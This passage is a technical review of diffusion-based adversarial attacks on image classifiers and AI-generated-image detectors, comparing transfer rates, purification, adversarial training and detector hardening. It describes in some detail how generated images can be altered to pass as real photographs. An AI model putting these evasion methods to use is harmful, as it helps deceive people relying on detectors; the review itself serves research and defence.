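Jianqi Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven main classifiers. Five are convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt), which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Four are transformers (ViT-B, Swin-B, DeiT-B and DeiT-S), which use attention to relate distant parts of a picture directly. Mixer-B and Mixer-L use neither convolution nor attention. The team computed the adversarial images on one classifier and submitted them to the other ten.

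With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, mean accuracy on the other classifiers fell from 89.4% to 39.2%. The 89.4% clean average includes ResNet-50; without it, the average is 89.0%. For each surrogate, the table compares DiffAttack with the strongest of five pixel attacks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Others' accuracy, best pixel attack (%) | Others' accuracy, DiffAttack (%) | Surrogate's accuracy, DiffAttack (%) |
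|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 3.7 |
| VGG-19 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 2.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 49.9 | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 22.2 | 1.9 |
| Swin-B | 40.6 | 38.8 | 9.9 |

DiffAttack is less successful than pixel attacks when the surrogate is Inception-v3 or ConvNeXt. Jianqi Chen and colleagues acknowledge the Inception-v3 result but say their images look better. The FID scores support this claim, at 62.3 for DiffAttack and 92.5 for PI-FGSM, the more successful attack. With ConvNeXt, DiffAttack also had the better FID, at 73.3 compared with 99.4 for the more successful S²I-FGSM.

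DiffAttack never brings its surrogate's accuracy to zero, while the pixel attacks usually do. The paper lists this as a weakness, along with poor transfer when the attack aims at a particular wrong label.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the averages for DiffAttack and S²I-FGSM are almost equal, but each attack is stronger on different classifiers. S²I-FGSM cut the average accuracy of VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 to 11.5%, compared with 26.1% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack was stronger on the four transformers, cutting their average accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 60.2% for S²I-FGSM. In this test, DiffAttack therefore worked better on classifiers built differently from the surrogate, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know what the target is.

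### ACA and SCA on ten classifiers

Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues tested ten classifiers, six convolutional networks and four transformers, and reported error rates instead of accuracy. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the other nine misclassified an average of 58.7% of ACA's images. The rate was 35.4% for Natural Color Fool, the older colour attack that transferred best, and 6.6% for the unaltered photographs.

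ACA's success rate varied little across the nine targets, from 54.9% to 64.6%, while Natural Color Fool's ranged from 19.1% to 55.9%. ACA's average also varied little with the choice of surrogate, staying between 54.4% and 59.5% for all four tested. This consistency could mean that ACA changes features every classifier relies on. It could also mean that many of its pictures have become hard for any viewer to recognise, and ACA's low similarity scores make that possibility difficult to dismiss.

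In a newer test, DiffAttack and ACA transferred about equally well. Yuhang Chen and colleagues ran both against DiffAttack's eleven classifiers, whose mean accuracy fell to 39.4% under DiffAttack and 38.6% under ACA. The two versions of APA, which first fits the generator to the photograph, lowered it to 28.0% and 17.7%.

Pan and colleagues report that SCA transfers better than ACA, with an average of 61.8% against 58.7% when ViT-B is the surrogate. But the two averages count different things. The ACA figure leaves out the surrogate, as an average for transfer should. The SCA figure includes ViT-B itself, which SCA fooled 89.0% of the time with full access to its weights. Averaging the same nine targets for both attacks removes the difference:

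| Surrogate | ACA (%) | SCA as published (%) | SCA without the surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9 | 60.9 | 57.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4 | 58.4 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| ViT-B | 58.7 | 61.8 | 58.7 |

The corrected averages support the claim that SCA's pictures stay much closer to the photographs than ACA's and transfer equally well. They don't support Pan and colleagues' stronger conclusion that closer agreement with the original picture improves transfer.

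SCA is also much faster than ACA, taking 10 seconds per picture against 125. Natural Color Fool takes about 10. For the 1,000 photographs in the benchmark, ACA needs about 35 hours and SCA under 3. Both are fast enough to attack a few chosen pictures, but the difference matters more to a defender who wants thousands of adversarial images for testing or training.

### An attack on the autoencoder alone

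Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, which can work without the denoising network. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, propose an attack (LTA) that uses only this part. It encodes the photograph, changes the clean latent and decodes the result, with no inversion, prompt or denoising. The objective is

$$\min_z\ -\mathbb E_{\tau}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(\tau(\mathcal D(z))),y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|\mathcal D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon,\,0\big),$$

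where $\tau$ is a random resizing and cropping and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The first term rewards errors that survive such handling. The second adds a penalty when a pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$, here 16 levels out of 255. The attack makes 150 updates, each averaged over four random versions of the picture. After every tenth update it smooths the change to the latent with a small blur.

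Shaar and colleagues compared LTA with DiffAttack and six newer pixel attacks on nine classifiers. Their published averages include the surrogate, as do those of Pan and colleagues. The table excludes the surrogate and gives the average error rate on the other eight classifiers.

| Surrogate | DiffAttack (%) | Best pixel attack (%) | LTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.9 | 82.2 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 56.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
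| VGG-16 | 61.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 |

LTA has the highest success rate with every surrogate, and its lead is widest on the targets that differ most from the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ViT-B 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best pixel attack and 29.4% for DiffAttack. All six pixel attacks did at least slightly better than DiffAttack on average with that surrogate, so DiffAttack no longer has the lead it had in 2023. The size of the gap is less certain, because Jianqi Chen and colleagues measured an error rate of 51.2% for DiffAttack on ViT-B with the same surrogate, compared with 29.4% here. The two tests may differ in their photographs, image processing and classifier weights.

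LTA is a strong attack, but it visibly damages the images. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people one picture at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. The viewers judged 91.5% of clean photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's pictures and only 19.0% of LTA's, which is about the same as for the pixel attack GI-FGSM. The researchers call the study small and treat it as a rough indication, but the 38-point gap between DiffAttack and LTA is unlikely to come from chance alone.

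LTA's average PSNR of 22.3 dB supports the same conclusion. It corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 20 levels, so a typical picture exceeds the 16-level budget that the penalty is supposed to encourage. The autoencoder causes part of this error, since encoding and decoding an unaltered photograph gives an error of about 13 levels.

Shaar and colleagues' own tests suggest that random resizing and cropping contributes less to transfer than they claim. They call it the main driver, but changing the latent alone gave an average error rate of 96.8%, and adding random resizing and cropping raised it only to 98.1%. Smoothing improved the pictures but cut the error rate to 82.0%. Resizing and cropping then raised it to 90.3%, so their main effect was to recover part of what smoothing lost.

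### Why the images transfer

Jianqi Chen and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's transfer to the two properties that led them to use a diffusion model. First, denoising leaves mostly larger changes that have some connection to the picture's content, and different classifiers may rely on many of the same large features. Second, the diffusion model serves as an extra surrogate, an implicit recogniser that the cross-attention loss is meant to mislead.

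Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues argue that an attack which searches only among natural-looking images should transfer regardless of the target's architecture. They add that diffusion models use self-attention, which makes them somewhat similar to transformers.

The evidence that misleading the implicit recogniser improves transfer is weak. The cross-attention loss improved transfer by only about one point. LTA has no denoising network to mislead and transfers better than DiffAttack, so an attack doesn't need an implicit recogniser to transfer well. Prompt guidance also helped DiffAttack, but it magnifies changes to the latent, and that alone could improve transfer.

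With ViT-B, a transformer, as the surrogate, ACA fooled the six convolutional networks 59.5% of the time and the three other transformers 57.1% of the time. Similarity to transformers therefore doesn't explain much either, because it should make ACA work best on transformers, especially when the surrogate is one too.

There is better evidence that changing large features helps an attack transfer. Shaar and colleagues separated each attack's changes to a picture into coarse and fine patterns, and found that LTA's changes were coarser than those of any attack they compared it with. This fits the explanation, but LTA's changes are also easy to see, and larger changes of any kind should transfer more often.

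*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* reports results for DiffPGD-MI, which adds ordinary pixel noise and then redraws the picture with a diffusion model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffPGD-MI fooled other classifiers 57.5% of the time on average, close to the 59.5% for ACA, which searches in the latent. But DiffPGD-MI transferred less evenly than ACA. It fooled ResNet-152, a close relative of ResNet-50, 78.9% of the time, but the transformer Swin-B only 26.5% of the time, where ACA reached 51.9%.

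The attacker's search method also affects success on unseen classifiers. APA can average its gradient over the unfinished images from several denoising steps, with random resizing, padding and brightness changes. This raised success on other classifiers from 48.3% to 62.4%, while success on the surrogate fell from 96.8% to 92.1%. Both versions used the same generator, so the gain came from fitting the surrogate less tightly.

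Two experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would test the role of large features by removing either the fine or the coarse part of each change, scaling the two versions to the same magnitude, and checking which still fools unseen classifiers. The second would test the implicit recogniser by repeating an attack with a generator trained on the same pictures without captions or labels. Transfer should drop if it depends on misleading a model that links words to image regions.

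The third experiment would control for general damage to the image by moving each latent in a random direction until the picture had changed as much as under the attack, then counting the classifiers' errors. If random changes caused nearly as many errors as the attack, there would be little transfer left to explain. General damage would probably explain only part of ACA's success, since ACA fools its surrogate about 88% of the time and other classifiers about 59%, and such damage can't account for that gap.

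### Purification

A defender can try to clean a picture before classifying it. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a chosen amount of noise to the picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. The noise obscures faint patterns, and the diffusion model reconstructs the picture from what remains. The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the details that the classifier needs.

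Diffusion purification works well against fine pixel noise, which a model trained on natural pictures doesn't tend to reproduce. A latent attack has already sent its changes through a denoiser, so the remaining changes are ones a diffusion model reproduces as part of a picture. In the idealised case used earlier for ACA's gradient, taking a picture a quarter of the way to pure noise and back keeps about 14% of a change in fine grain, but nearly all of an even shift across a whole channel.

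The DiffAttack and ACA papers both tested DiffPure. The first four rows below come from DiffAttack, by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, who attacked and defended the same Inception-v3 model. The last three come from ACA, by Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues, who computed the images on ViT-B and tested them on an adversarially trained Inception-v3.

| Pictures | Error without DiffPure (%) | Error with DiffPure (%) |
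|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 100.0 | 78.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 61.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | 82.6 | 67.8 |
| DiffAttack | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| ACA | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Natural Color Fool | 27.4 | 39.6 |
| Untouched photographs | 6.8 | 15.4 |

DiffPure restored 13.9 points of accuracy on DiffAttack's images, the smallest gain for any of the eight attacks tested. Jianqi Chen and colleagues take this as proof of DiffAttack's robustness. However, PI-FGSM caused more errors than DiffAttack both before and after purification.

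DiffPure raised the classifier's error rate on both ACA's images and untouched photographs. Without purification, the error rate was 53 percentage points higher on ACA's images than on the photographs, and with purification it was 48 points higher. DiffPure therefore removed a small part of the attack's effect but added more errors than it removed. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues say that DiffPure lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, which makes the remaining adversarial change more effective.

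*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) found the same pattern with other attacks. MI-FGSM became noticeably weaker under DiffPure, while AdvDiff and SD-NAE, which alters the prompt's embedding, kept most of their strength.

Purification was more effective in other studies. In *ScoreAdv*, it cut DiffAttack's success by 33 to 42 points, much more than in the original DiffAttack paper. *StyleAT* (2026), on face recognition, reports that DiffPure raised accuracy by up to 36.6% against DiffPrivate, an attack that also uses a diffusion model. It says purification works there because the adversarial change fits the way latent diffusion models behave, which is the usual explanation for why purification fails. Giving the same reason for both outcomes suggests that the reason is incomplete.

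An attack's ability to survive purification may depend more on how coarse its changes are than on whether a denoiser produced them. Shaar and colleagues tested the purification defence DiffPure on adversarial images computed with ResNet-50. LTA still caused errors 63.9% of the time, DiffAttack 35.5% and the best pixel attack 29.4%. LTA's images never pass through a denoiser, but LTA and DiffAttack each kept about 70% of their average undefended success rate, compared with about 33% for the pixel attack BFA. This comparison is rough because the defended and undefended figures may not cover the same targets.

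Newer purifiers try to counter such images directly. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that ordinary purification fails because it repeats the generation process without countering the guidance that made the picture adversarial. Its defence blurs the picture to disrupt that guidance. On unrestricted images made from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, it was on average 10% more accurate than an earlier purification method. It is doubtful that the blur would help against ACA, since blurring a recoloured sky leaves the new colour in place.

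### Adversarial training

How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the attacks used in it. Training Inception-v3 on pixel attacks from several models gave it no protection against ACA, which fooled the ordinary version 58.8% of the time and the adversarially trained version 59.8% of the time.

DiffAttack's test included four models with this kind of training. DiffAttack was the strongest of the eight attacks on three of them, and PI-FGSM was slightly stronger on the fourth. The four models' accuracy on DiffAttack's images ranged from 43.1% to 58.3%.

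The best result for adversarial training comes from the APA paper, with a vision transformer called ViT-B-CvSt. The strongest version of APA fooled this model 42.1% of the time, compared with more than 70% for every other defence in the test. ACA fooled it more often, at 51.1%, although it was weaker than APA against all the other defences. ACA may do better on this model because APA stays closer to the original picture, and training on small changes offers more protection when the changes are small. Both attacks are still effective, since the model mislabels only 8.4% of clean photographs.

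Shaar and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack had a 46.5% success rate against adversarially trained models, compared with 40.9% to 44.8% for the six pixel attacks. Such different attacks are unlikely to agree so closely by chance. The defended models probably mislabel close to 40% of the clean photographs too, in which case these figures overstate the attacks' effect, and DiffAttack added only a few percentage points.

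*StyleAT* more directly trains models on changes in a face's appearance instead of pixel noise. The trained models resisted such changes better, including attacks not used in training, and were also more robust against DiffPrivate. Jianqi Chen and colleagues suggest training ordinary classifiers on DiffAttack's images, but at 30 seconds an image, one graphics card would need more than a year to make an ImageNet-sized training set of over a million images.

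### When the attacker knows the defence

In the tests of DiffAttack, ACA, APA and LTA described above, the attacker computes the images on an undefended surrogate, and the defence is applied afterwards. LTA's random resizing and cropping is meant to prepare images for ordinary handling, but not for purification. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and includes it in the optimisation, could still use the images computed without it if those worked better. The published error rates therefore understate what such an attacker could achieve.

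Tests with pixel attacks show that a weak attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is. An adaptive attack on DiffPure must pass the gradient through all the denoising steps, and earlier evaluations approximated that gradient to save memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes it exactly. Under an 8/255 bound, its attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier behind one diffusion purifier to 35.5%. An older method, also called DiffAttack, had left accuracy at 67.7%, so nearly half of the apparent robustness was due to the weaker attack.

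These evaluations take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purifier with only nine denoising steps, few enough to compute an exact gradient, and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 updates. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs. Randomness makes evaluation harder still, because a purifier draws new noise on every run and may cause an error on an image it handled correctly just before.

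A defence that only hides the gradient can look strong until an attacker works around it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification* deliberately uses operations that stop the gradient from reaching the attacker, and counts the resulting accuracy as robustness. But an attacker could easily imitate blurring, one of these operations, with an ordinary differentiable filter, which would restore a usable gradient.

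*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies purifiers for the full-resolution web pages that AI agents read, and it tests attackers who know about the defence separately from those who don't. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, the purifier DC-4 kept 87.5% accuracy on 60 attacked inputs, while DiffCAP kept only 28.3%. Both kept about 90% on clean inputs. Separating the two kinds of test in the same way would make results for DiffAttack and ACA much easier to interpret.

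### Newer targets

ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 date from 2014 and 2015, and even ConvNeXt is from 2022. They remain convenient for comparing attacks, but success against them is weak evidence of success against the systems people now use to interpret pictures. Many of these systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in free text.

An ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 labels, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as a full error. A vision-language model may just answer "a dog", in which case the attack achieves nothing. Many researchers therefore try to produce a particular false description rather than any error. DiffAttack transferred poorly between classifiers when it was similarly aimed at a particular wrong label.

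*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes two diffusion attacks on such models, AdvDiffVLM and PSI. Both use pretrained diffusion models but take their gradients from surrogate image encoders, so they depend on transfer in the same way as DiffAttack and ACA. The APA team also extended its method to answering questions about pictures.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) examines what limits transfer between vision-language models. Different models can rely on different parts of a picture for the same answer, so an attack fitted to the parts one model uses often misses those another uses. Models rely more consistently on the regions that the text refers to, but existing attacks don't disrupt these regions enough. An attack that concentrates on them transferred better, including to commercial systems. DiffAttack's cross-attention loss has a similar aim and might be more useful against vision-language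 models than it was against classifiers, but that would need testing.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 50 papers, including 18 on diffusion attacks on image classifiers and ten on vision-language models. It concludes that diffusion-based attacks have yet to close the gap in results on the leading proprietary models. DiffAttack's 60.8% error rate and ACA's 58.7% are therefore best read as results for older classifiers, not as estimates of how often the same images would mislead a current commercial model.

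## What this means for detecting AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, real and generated, so an attacker can search for changes that make it label a generated picture as real, much as DiffAttack and ACA search for changes that mislead an object classifier. When an attack uses diffusion inversion to redraw a photograph with Stable Diffusion, the result is partly generated, so a detector might flag it even if the attacker only wanted to fool an object classifier.

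### Two ways to recognise a generated picture

A trained detector learns from a large set of images labelled as photographs or generated pictures. Some developers train a whole convolutional network, such as ResNet-50. Others keep CLIP's image encoder fixed and train only a final layer on its output, as in UnivFD. Either way, the detector learns whatever features separate the two groups in that set, often faint patterns that one generator leaves in fine texture.

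Such cues can fail on pictures from other generators. Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, trained a detector on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It detected all the test pictures from that generator, but only 1.5% of those from ADM, an earlier diffusion model, and 0.1% of those from BigGAN, even though nobody had altered these pictures to avoid detection.

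Reconstruction-based detectors instead measure how well a generative model can redraw a picture. The simplest, AEROBLADE, passes the picture through a generator's encoder and decoder and measures the difference:

$$\Delta(x)=d\big(x,\ \mathcal D(\mathcal E(x))\big),$$

where $d$ is LPIPS. A generated picture came out of such a decoder in the first place, so the autoencoder can usually reproduce it closely. A photograph contains detail that the autoencoder loses, the same loss that limits every inversion method. AEROBLADE therefore labels a picture as generated if $\Delta(x)$ is below a threshold, and it needs no training.

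DIRE runs a full cycle of inversion and denoising and uses the pixel-by-pixel error between an image and its reconstruction. LaRE² adds noise to the clean latent and uses the error in the diffusion model's noise prediction. Both methods depend on the reconstruction process and on an ordinary trained neural classifier.

Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen photograph. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. A detector that scores below 50% usually rates the photograph as more likely to be generated.

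### Pixel attacks on trained detectors

Diao and colleagues developed an attack that alters a picture's frequency components, its mixture of coarse and fine patterns. With full access to the detector, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of pictures on average. When they altered the pictures using one detector and tested them on others, the average fell to 50.5%. They attacked only pictures the detectors had labelled correctly, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate these figures. The altered pictures stayed close to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.94.

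The transfer average combines two kinds of error, generated pictures accepted as real and photographs flagged as generated. Diao and colleagues separated them for several detectors. LGrad, which looks for low-level traces, accepted 85.8% of generated pictures as real and flagged 14.6% of photographs, giving an overall error rate of 50.2%. UnivFD accepted only 1.7% of generated pictures but flagged 31.5% of photographs. The researchers think UnivFD resists better because CLIP's features depend more on a picture's overall meaning than on fine texture.

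*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) did not find that resistance in a broader test. It attacked four detectors, including UnivFD, without using the target detector's internals. The strongest attack lowered average AUROC from 87.5% to about zero. The attack altered both photographs and generated pictures, and a score near zero means that the detectors almost always rated the photographs as more likely to be AI-generated than the generated pictures.

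The near-total failure may partly reflect the choice of models. All four detectors were trained on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures, so a surrogate and its target were more alike than an attacker could normally expect. Mavali and colleagues also attacked the commercial detector HIVE, whose AUROC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%. This is a serious loss for a tool that people may rely on as evidence, but HIVE still ranked a generated picture above a photograph about three times out of four. The company confirmed the result after the researchers reported it privately.

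*RAID* (2025) provides a public set of transferable adversarial images so that developers can test detectors without computing attacks themselves. It covers seven recent detectors and concludes that they are not reliable enough for wide use unless they are properly robust to attack. Mavali and colleagues criticise the dataset because the adversarial noise in its images is too visible, and because its creators didn't test whether the images still fool detectors after realistic compression or resizing.

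### Searching the latent for a picture that passes

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) link latent optimisation to detection most directly, in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. They kept the prompt and Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged and searched for starting noise that would make the generator produce an image that a detector classified as real. They had full access to the two detectors they attacked, one based on ResNet-50 and one on CLIP. Like AdvDiff, their method generates new images, so it doesn't need to invert a photograph.

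Both detectors correctly flagged the pictures drawn from unaltered noise. The team then found noise that fooled them for every one of 1,000 prompts, each naming an ImageNet class. They could try fresh starting points until they had six successes for each prompt, so this doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. In a separate test with a prompt for a cat and a fixed set of 200 starting points, 164 attempts (82%) succeeded.

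Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to "latent prior bias". They argue that detectors learn shortcuts tied to the starting noise, when they should learn the marks that the generator's fixed parts, such as its denoising network and decoder, leave on an image regardless of its content. This is plausible because earlier research found that a classifier can learn to identify which random seed produced an image.

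The attack alone doesn't establish that explanation. With the prompt and generator fixed, the starting noise determines everything else about the picture, including the pose, lighting and background. If changing the noise fools a detector, the detector is reacting to something that varies between pictures, but it hasn't necessarily learned patterns peculiar to the noise. Latent attacks also fool ordinary object classifiers, which have no such bias.

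*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing generated picture, partially inverts it, and alters the resulting latent. DiffAttack uses the diffusion model as an extra recogniser through its cross-attention loss, but this method does not. That loss would make little sense here, because a picture of a cat has a region that matches the word "cat" but none that matches "generated".

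In their transfer test, every picture made using a ResNet-50 detector also fooled a DenseNet-121 detector. A pixel attack with almost the same SSIM (0.79, compared with 0.78 for these pictures) succeeded 15.4% of the time. The difference is large, but it comes from a single pair of convolutional networks. Diao and colleagues report a much higher SSIM, 0.94, for their frequency attack, though they used different pictures.

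The method won a 2025 contest on evading deepfake detectors, scoring 2,740 points against 2,709 for the runner-up among 13 teams. The contest added up the SSIM of every successful picture, so it rewarded closeness to the original as well as success. But Pei and colleagues used several white-box classifiers in their search, so the win is weaker evidence of transfer than the result on the unseen DenseNet-121.

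### Training detectors on latent-optimised images

Zhou and colleagues added 6,000 of their successful adversarial images, labelled as generated, to the training data and trained the detectors further. The original training data came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the test collection, GenImage, covers eight generators. The table gives the accuracy before and after this training.

| Detector and what changed in training | Eight generators, before (%) | After (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4, before (%) | After (%) |
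|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole network | 70.2 | 74.1 | 99.3 | 84.1 |
| CLIP, final layer only | 79.2 | 84.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| CLIP, whole network | 79.2 | 85.0 | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| CLIP, final layer and small LoRA additions | 79.2 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 97.5 |

The best version gained 15 points overall, mostly on generators unlike Stable Diffusion. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 97.3% on BigGAN and from 53.8% to 83.8% on ADM. ResNet-50 gained only 4 points on average and lost 15 on the generator it had already been trained on, so the method's results depend heavily on the detector and on how much of it the training changes.

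Training the LoRA version on pixel attacks instead gave only 81.8–83.5%. This suggests that the gain came from the latent-optimised pictures rather than from LoRA alone, and supports the idea that detectors learn less from pixel noise about how generators produce images. But the comparison doesn't include training on 6,000 extra pictures generated from ordinary random noise, which would show whether the training pictures need to fool a detector or whether more variety would have helped almost as much.

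The retrained detectors were also more resistant when the attack was repeated. The attack succeeded on 75% of 100 ImageNet labels against the original CLIP detector, 57% against the detector with a trained final layer, and 25% against the one with LoRA additions. The average search took 161 updates against the LoRA version, compared with 44 against the original. These are white-box results, so the improvement doesn't depend on hiding the detector from the attacker.

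The best retrained detector recognised 96.8% of the pictures in GenImage++, which come from newer generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. The best earlier detector trained on the same source recognised 73.5%. But GenImage++ contains only generated pictures, so a detector that labelled every picture as generated would score 100%.

Chameleon contains photographs as well as realistic generated pictures found online. The retrained detector recognised only 33.9% of its generated pictures, but 90.2% of its photographs. Overall accuracy was 66.1%, still better than the 62.6% of the best competing detector trained on the same source. If a platform used the retrained detector on 1,000 such pictures, ten of them generated, it would find about three of the ten and wrongly flag about 97 photographs.

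### Why reconstruction error is easy to disturb

A reconstruction-based detector measures the small difference, or error, between a picture and its nearly identical reconstruction. A change too faint for a person to see can still be large compared with that error. Suppose that generated pictures have an average error of 0.02, photographs average 0.05, and the threshold is 0.035. Raising a generated picture's error from 0.02 to 0.04 would make the detector classify it as a photograph.

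*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box attacks on three detectors, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE. Each detector was tested on four generators, with 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated pictures in each test. The attacks reduced accuracy to nearly zero in all twelve combinations of detector and generator.

Jiang and colleagues also computed attacks on one detection method and tested them on another trained on images from a different generator. Average accuracy was between 49.3% and 52.0%, depending on the pair of methods. They found that the attacked pictures mostly received the same label, whether they were photographs or generated, which gives an accuracy of about 50% on a balanced test set. If that label is "real", the altered fakes pass as photographs. If it is "generated", the detector wrongly flags real photographs but still catches the fakes.

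To explain the weakness, the team compared the change in the detector's features with the size of the original features:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}})-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the reconstruction error used as the feature, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image. For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the feature by almost its own size. LaRE² had lower values, and training made it more robust.

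The distinction between white-box and transfer attacks is less clear for detectors without a trained classifier. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) point out in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that the autoencoder is in effect the classifier. Anyone who makes images with an open generator already has that autoencoder, which is also the one a defender would most want to use.

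The paper tested attacks on AEROBLADE and two successors, HFI and RDD, using 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs. Changes smaller than the usual limit for pixel attacks generally made all three detectors unreliable, with an AUROC of 50% or less. SSIM stayed around 0.96, but LPIPS rose to between 0.24 and 0.38, which is high for changes that the paper calls imperceptible. Attacks computed on one generator's autoencoder also worked when the detector used another generator's.

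The sample is small, as Demchenko and colleagues acknowledge, and someone using a closed generator may not have its autoencoder. Even so, the two 2026 studies reached the same result with different attacks and mostly different detectors. The 2024 frequency attack provides further evidence, because Diao and colleagues computed it on a trained detector instead. It lowered AEROBLADE's average precision, another measure of ranking, from 80.0% to 43.1% and DIRE's from 100% to 40.8%. A defender therefore can't assume that a reconstruction-based detector will catch what a trained one misses.

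### Would a regenerated photograph be flagged?

DiffAttack, ACA and SCA all produce their final images with Stable Diffusion's decoder. Even when DiffAttack inverts an image only partway, the whole image passes through the encoder and decoder, including areas that the attack barely changes. This first pass removes much of the detail that the autoencoder can't preserve, so a second pass should remove less. A detector using the same autoencoder should then measure a low reconstruction error and label the reconstructed photograph as generated.

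The closest measurement comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested diffusion purification by passing unattacked pictures through a diffusion model before giving them to the detectors. Accuracy dropped to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. According to the team, this happened because the extra pass erases the differences in reconstruction error that separate photographs from generated pictures.

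A detector would score about 50% whether it flagged every image as generated or accepted every image as real, so this overall accuracy is consistent with redrawn photographs looking generated but doesn't show that they do. Purification adds random noise, whereas DDIM inversion follows a fixed path, so the two may leave different traces.

Some indirect evidence comes from DRCT, a method that trains detectors to tell photographs from copies redrawn by a diffusion model. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, two DRCT detectors recognised 69.4% and 73.5% of the pictures in GenImage++ as AI-generated. Seven other detectors with the same generator in their training data recognised at most 37.0%. Training on redrawn photographs therefore seems to help detect fully generated pictures, which suggests that the two kinds of image share some traces.

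Optimising the latent doesn't necessarily remove these traces. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same denoising network and decoder produced both the attacked pictures and the ordinary ones, and a retrained detector resisted 75% of new attacks. The researchers suggest that such training might also help with pictures made from inverted latents, but leave that for future work. A direct test would be to redraw photographs at several inversion depths, with and without an attack, and count how many each detector flags.

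A detector that flagged a redrawn photograph would be right that a generator had produced the pixels, but the photograph might still show a real event. A newsroom that needs to know whether the event took place can't determine that from a score for generator traces.

### Making detectors more robust

Adversarial training has produced mixed results. Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE and LaRE² on pixel attacks and then attacked them again.

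| Generator | DIRE, clean (%) | DIRE, attacked (%) | LaRE², clean (%) | LaRE², attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 23.1 |
| FLUX | 85.6 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 90.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 27.9 |
| VQDM | 76.4 | 3.4 | 75.5 | 38.5 |

DIRE became less accurate on clean pictures and gained almost no protection. LaRE² did well on FLUX, where the attack changed its features least, but still failed on most attacked pictures from the other generators. Diao and colleagues also had little success with trained detectors. Several fell to about 50% accuracy on clean pictures, and one version of UnivFD kept 95.5% on clean pictures but misclassified every attacked one.

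These failures make the 2025 result more interesting, because training on latent-optimised pictures improved both accuracy on other generators and resistance to the latent attack. The two kinds of result aren't directly comparable, however, because Zhou and colleagues repeated only the latent attack. A detector that resists it might still fail against pixel noise.

Another option is to change the features a detector uses. Mavali and colleagues replaced CLIP's standard encoder with RobustCLIP, a version trained to withstand adversarial changes. A developer can do this without training a detector from scratch. Under their strongest attack, AUROC rose from zero to 75.7%. The attacker in that test didn't have access to the detector's internals, so 75.7% isn't a worst-case figure.

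How much combining detectors helps depends on what they measure. Demchenko and colleagues combined three autoencoders by taking the lowest reconstruction error. This covers more generators, but the combination sometimes did worse than the best single autoencoder, even on clean pictures. Newer autoencoders reconstruct all images more accurately, including photographs, which can make a photograph look generated. The attacks still worked, because all three autoencoders provide the same kind of evidence.

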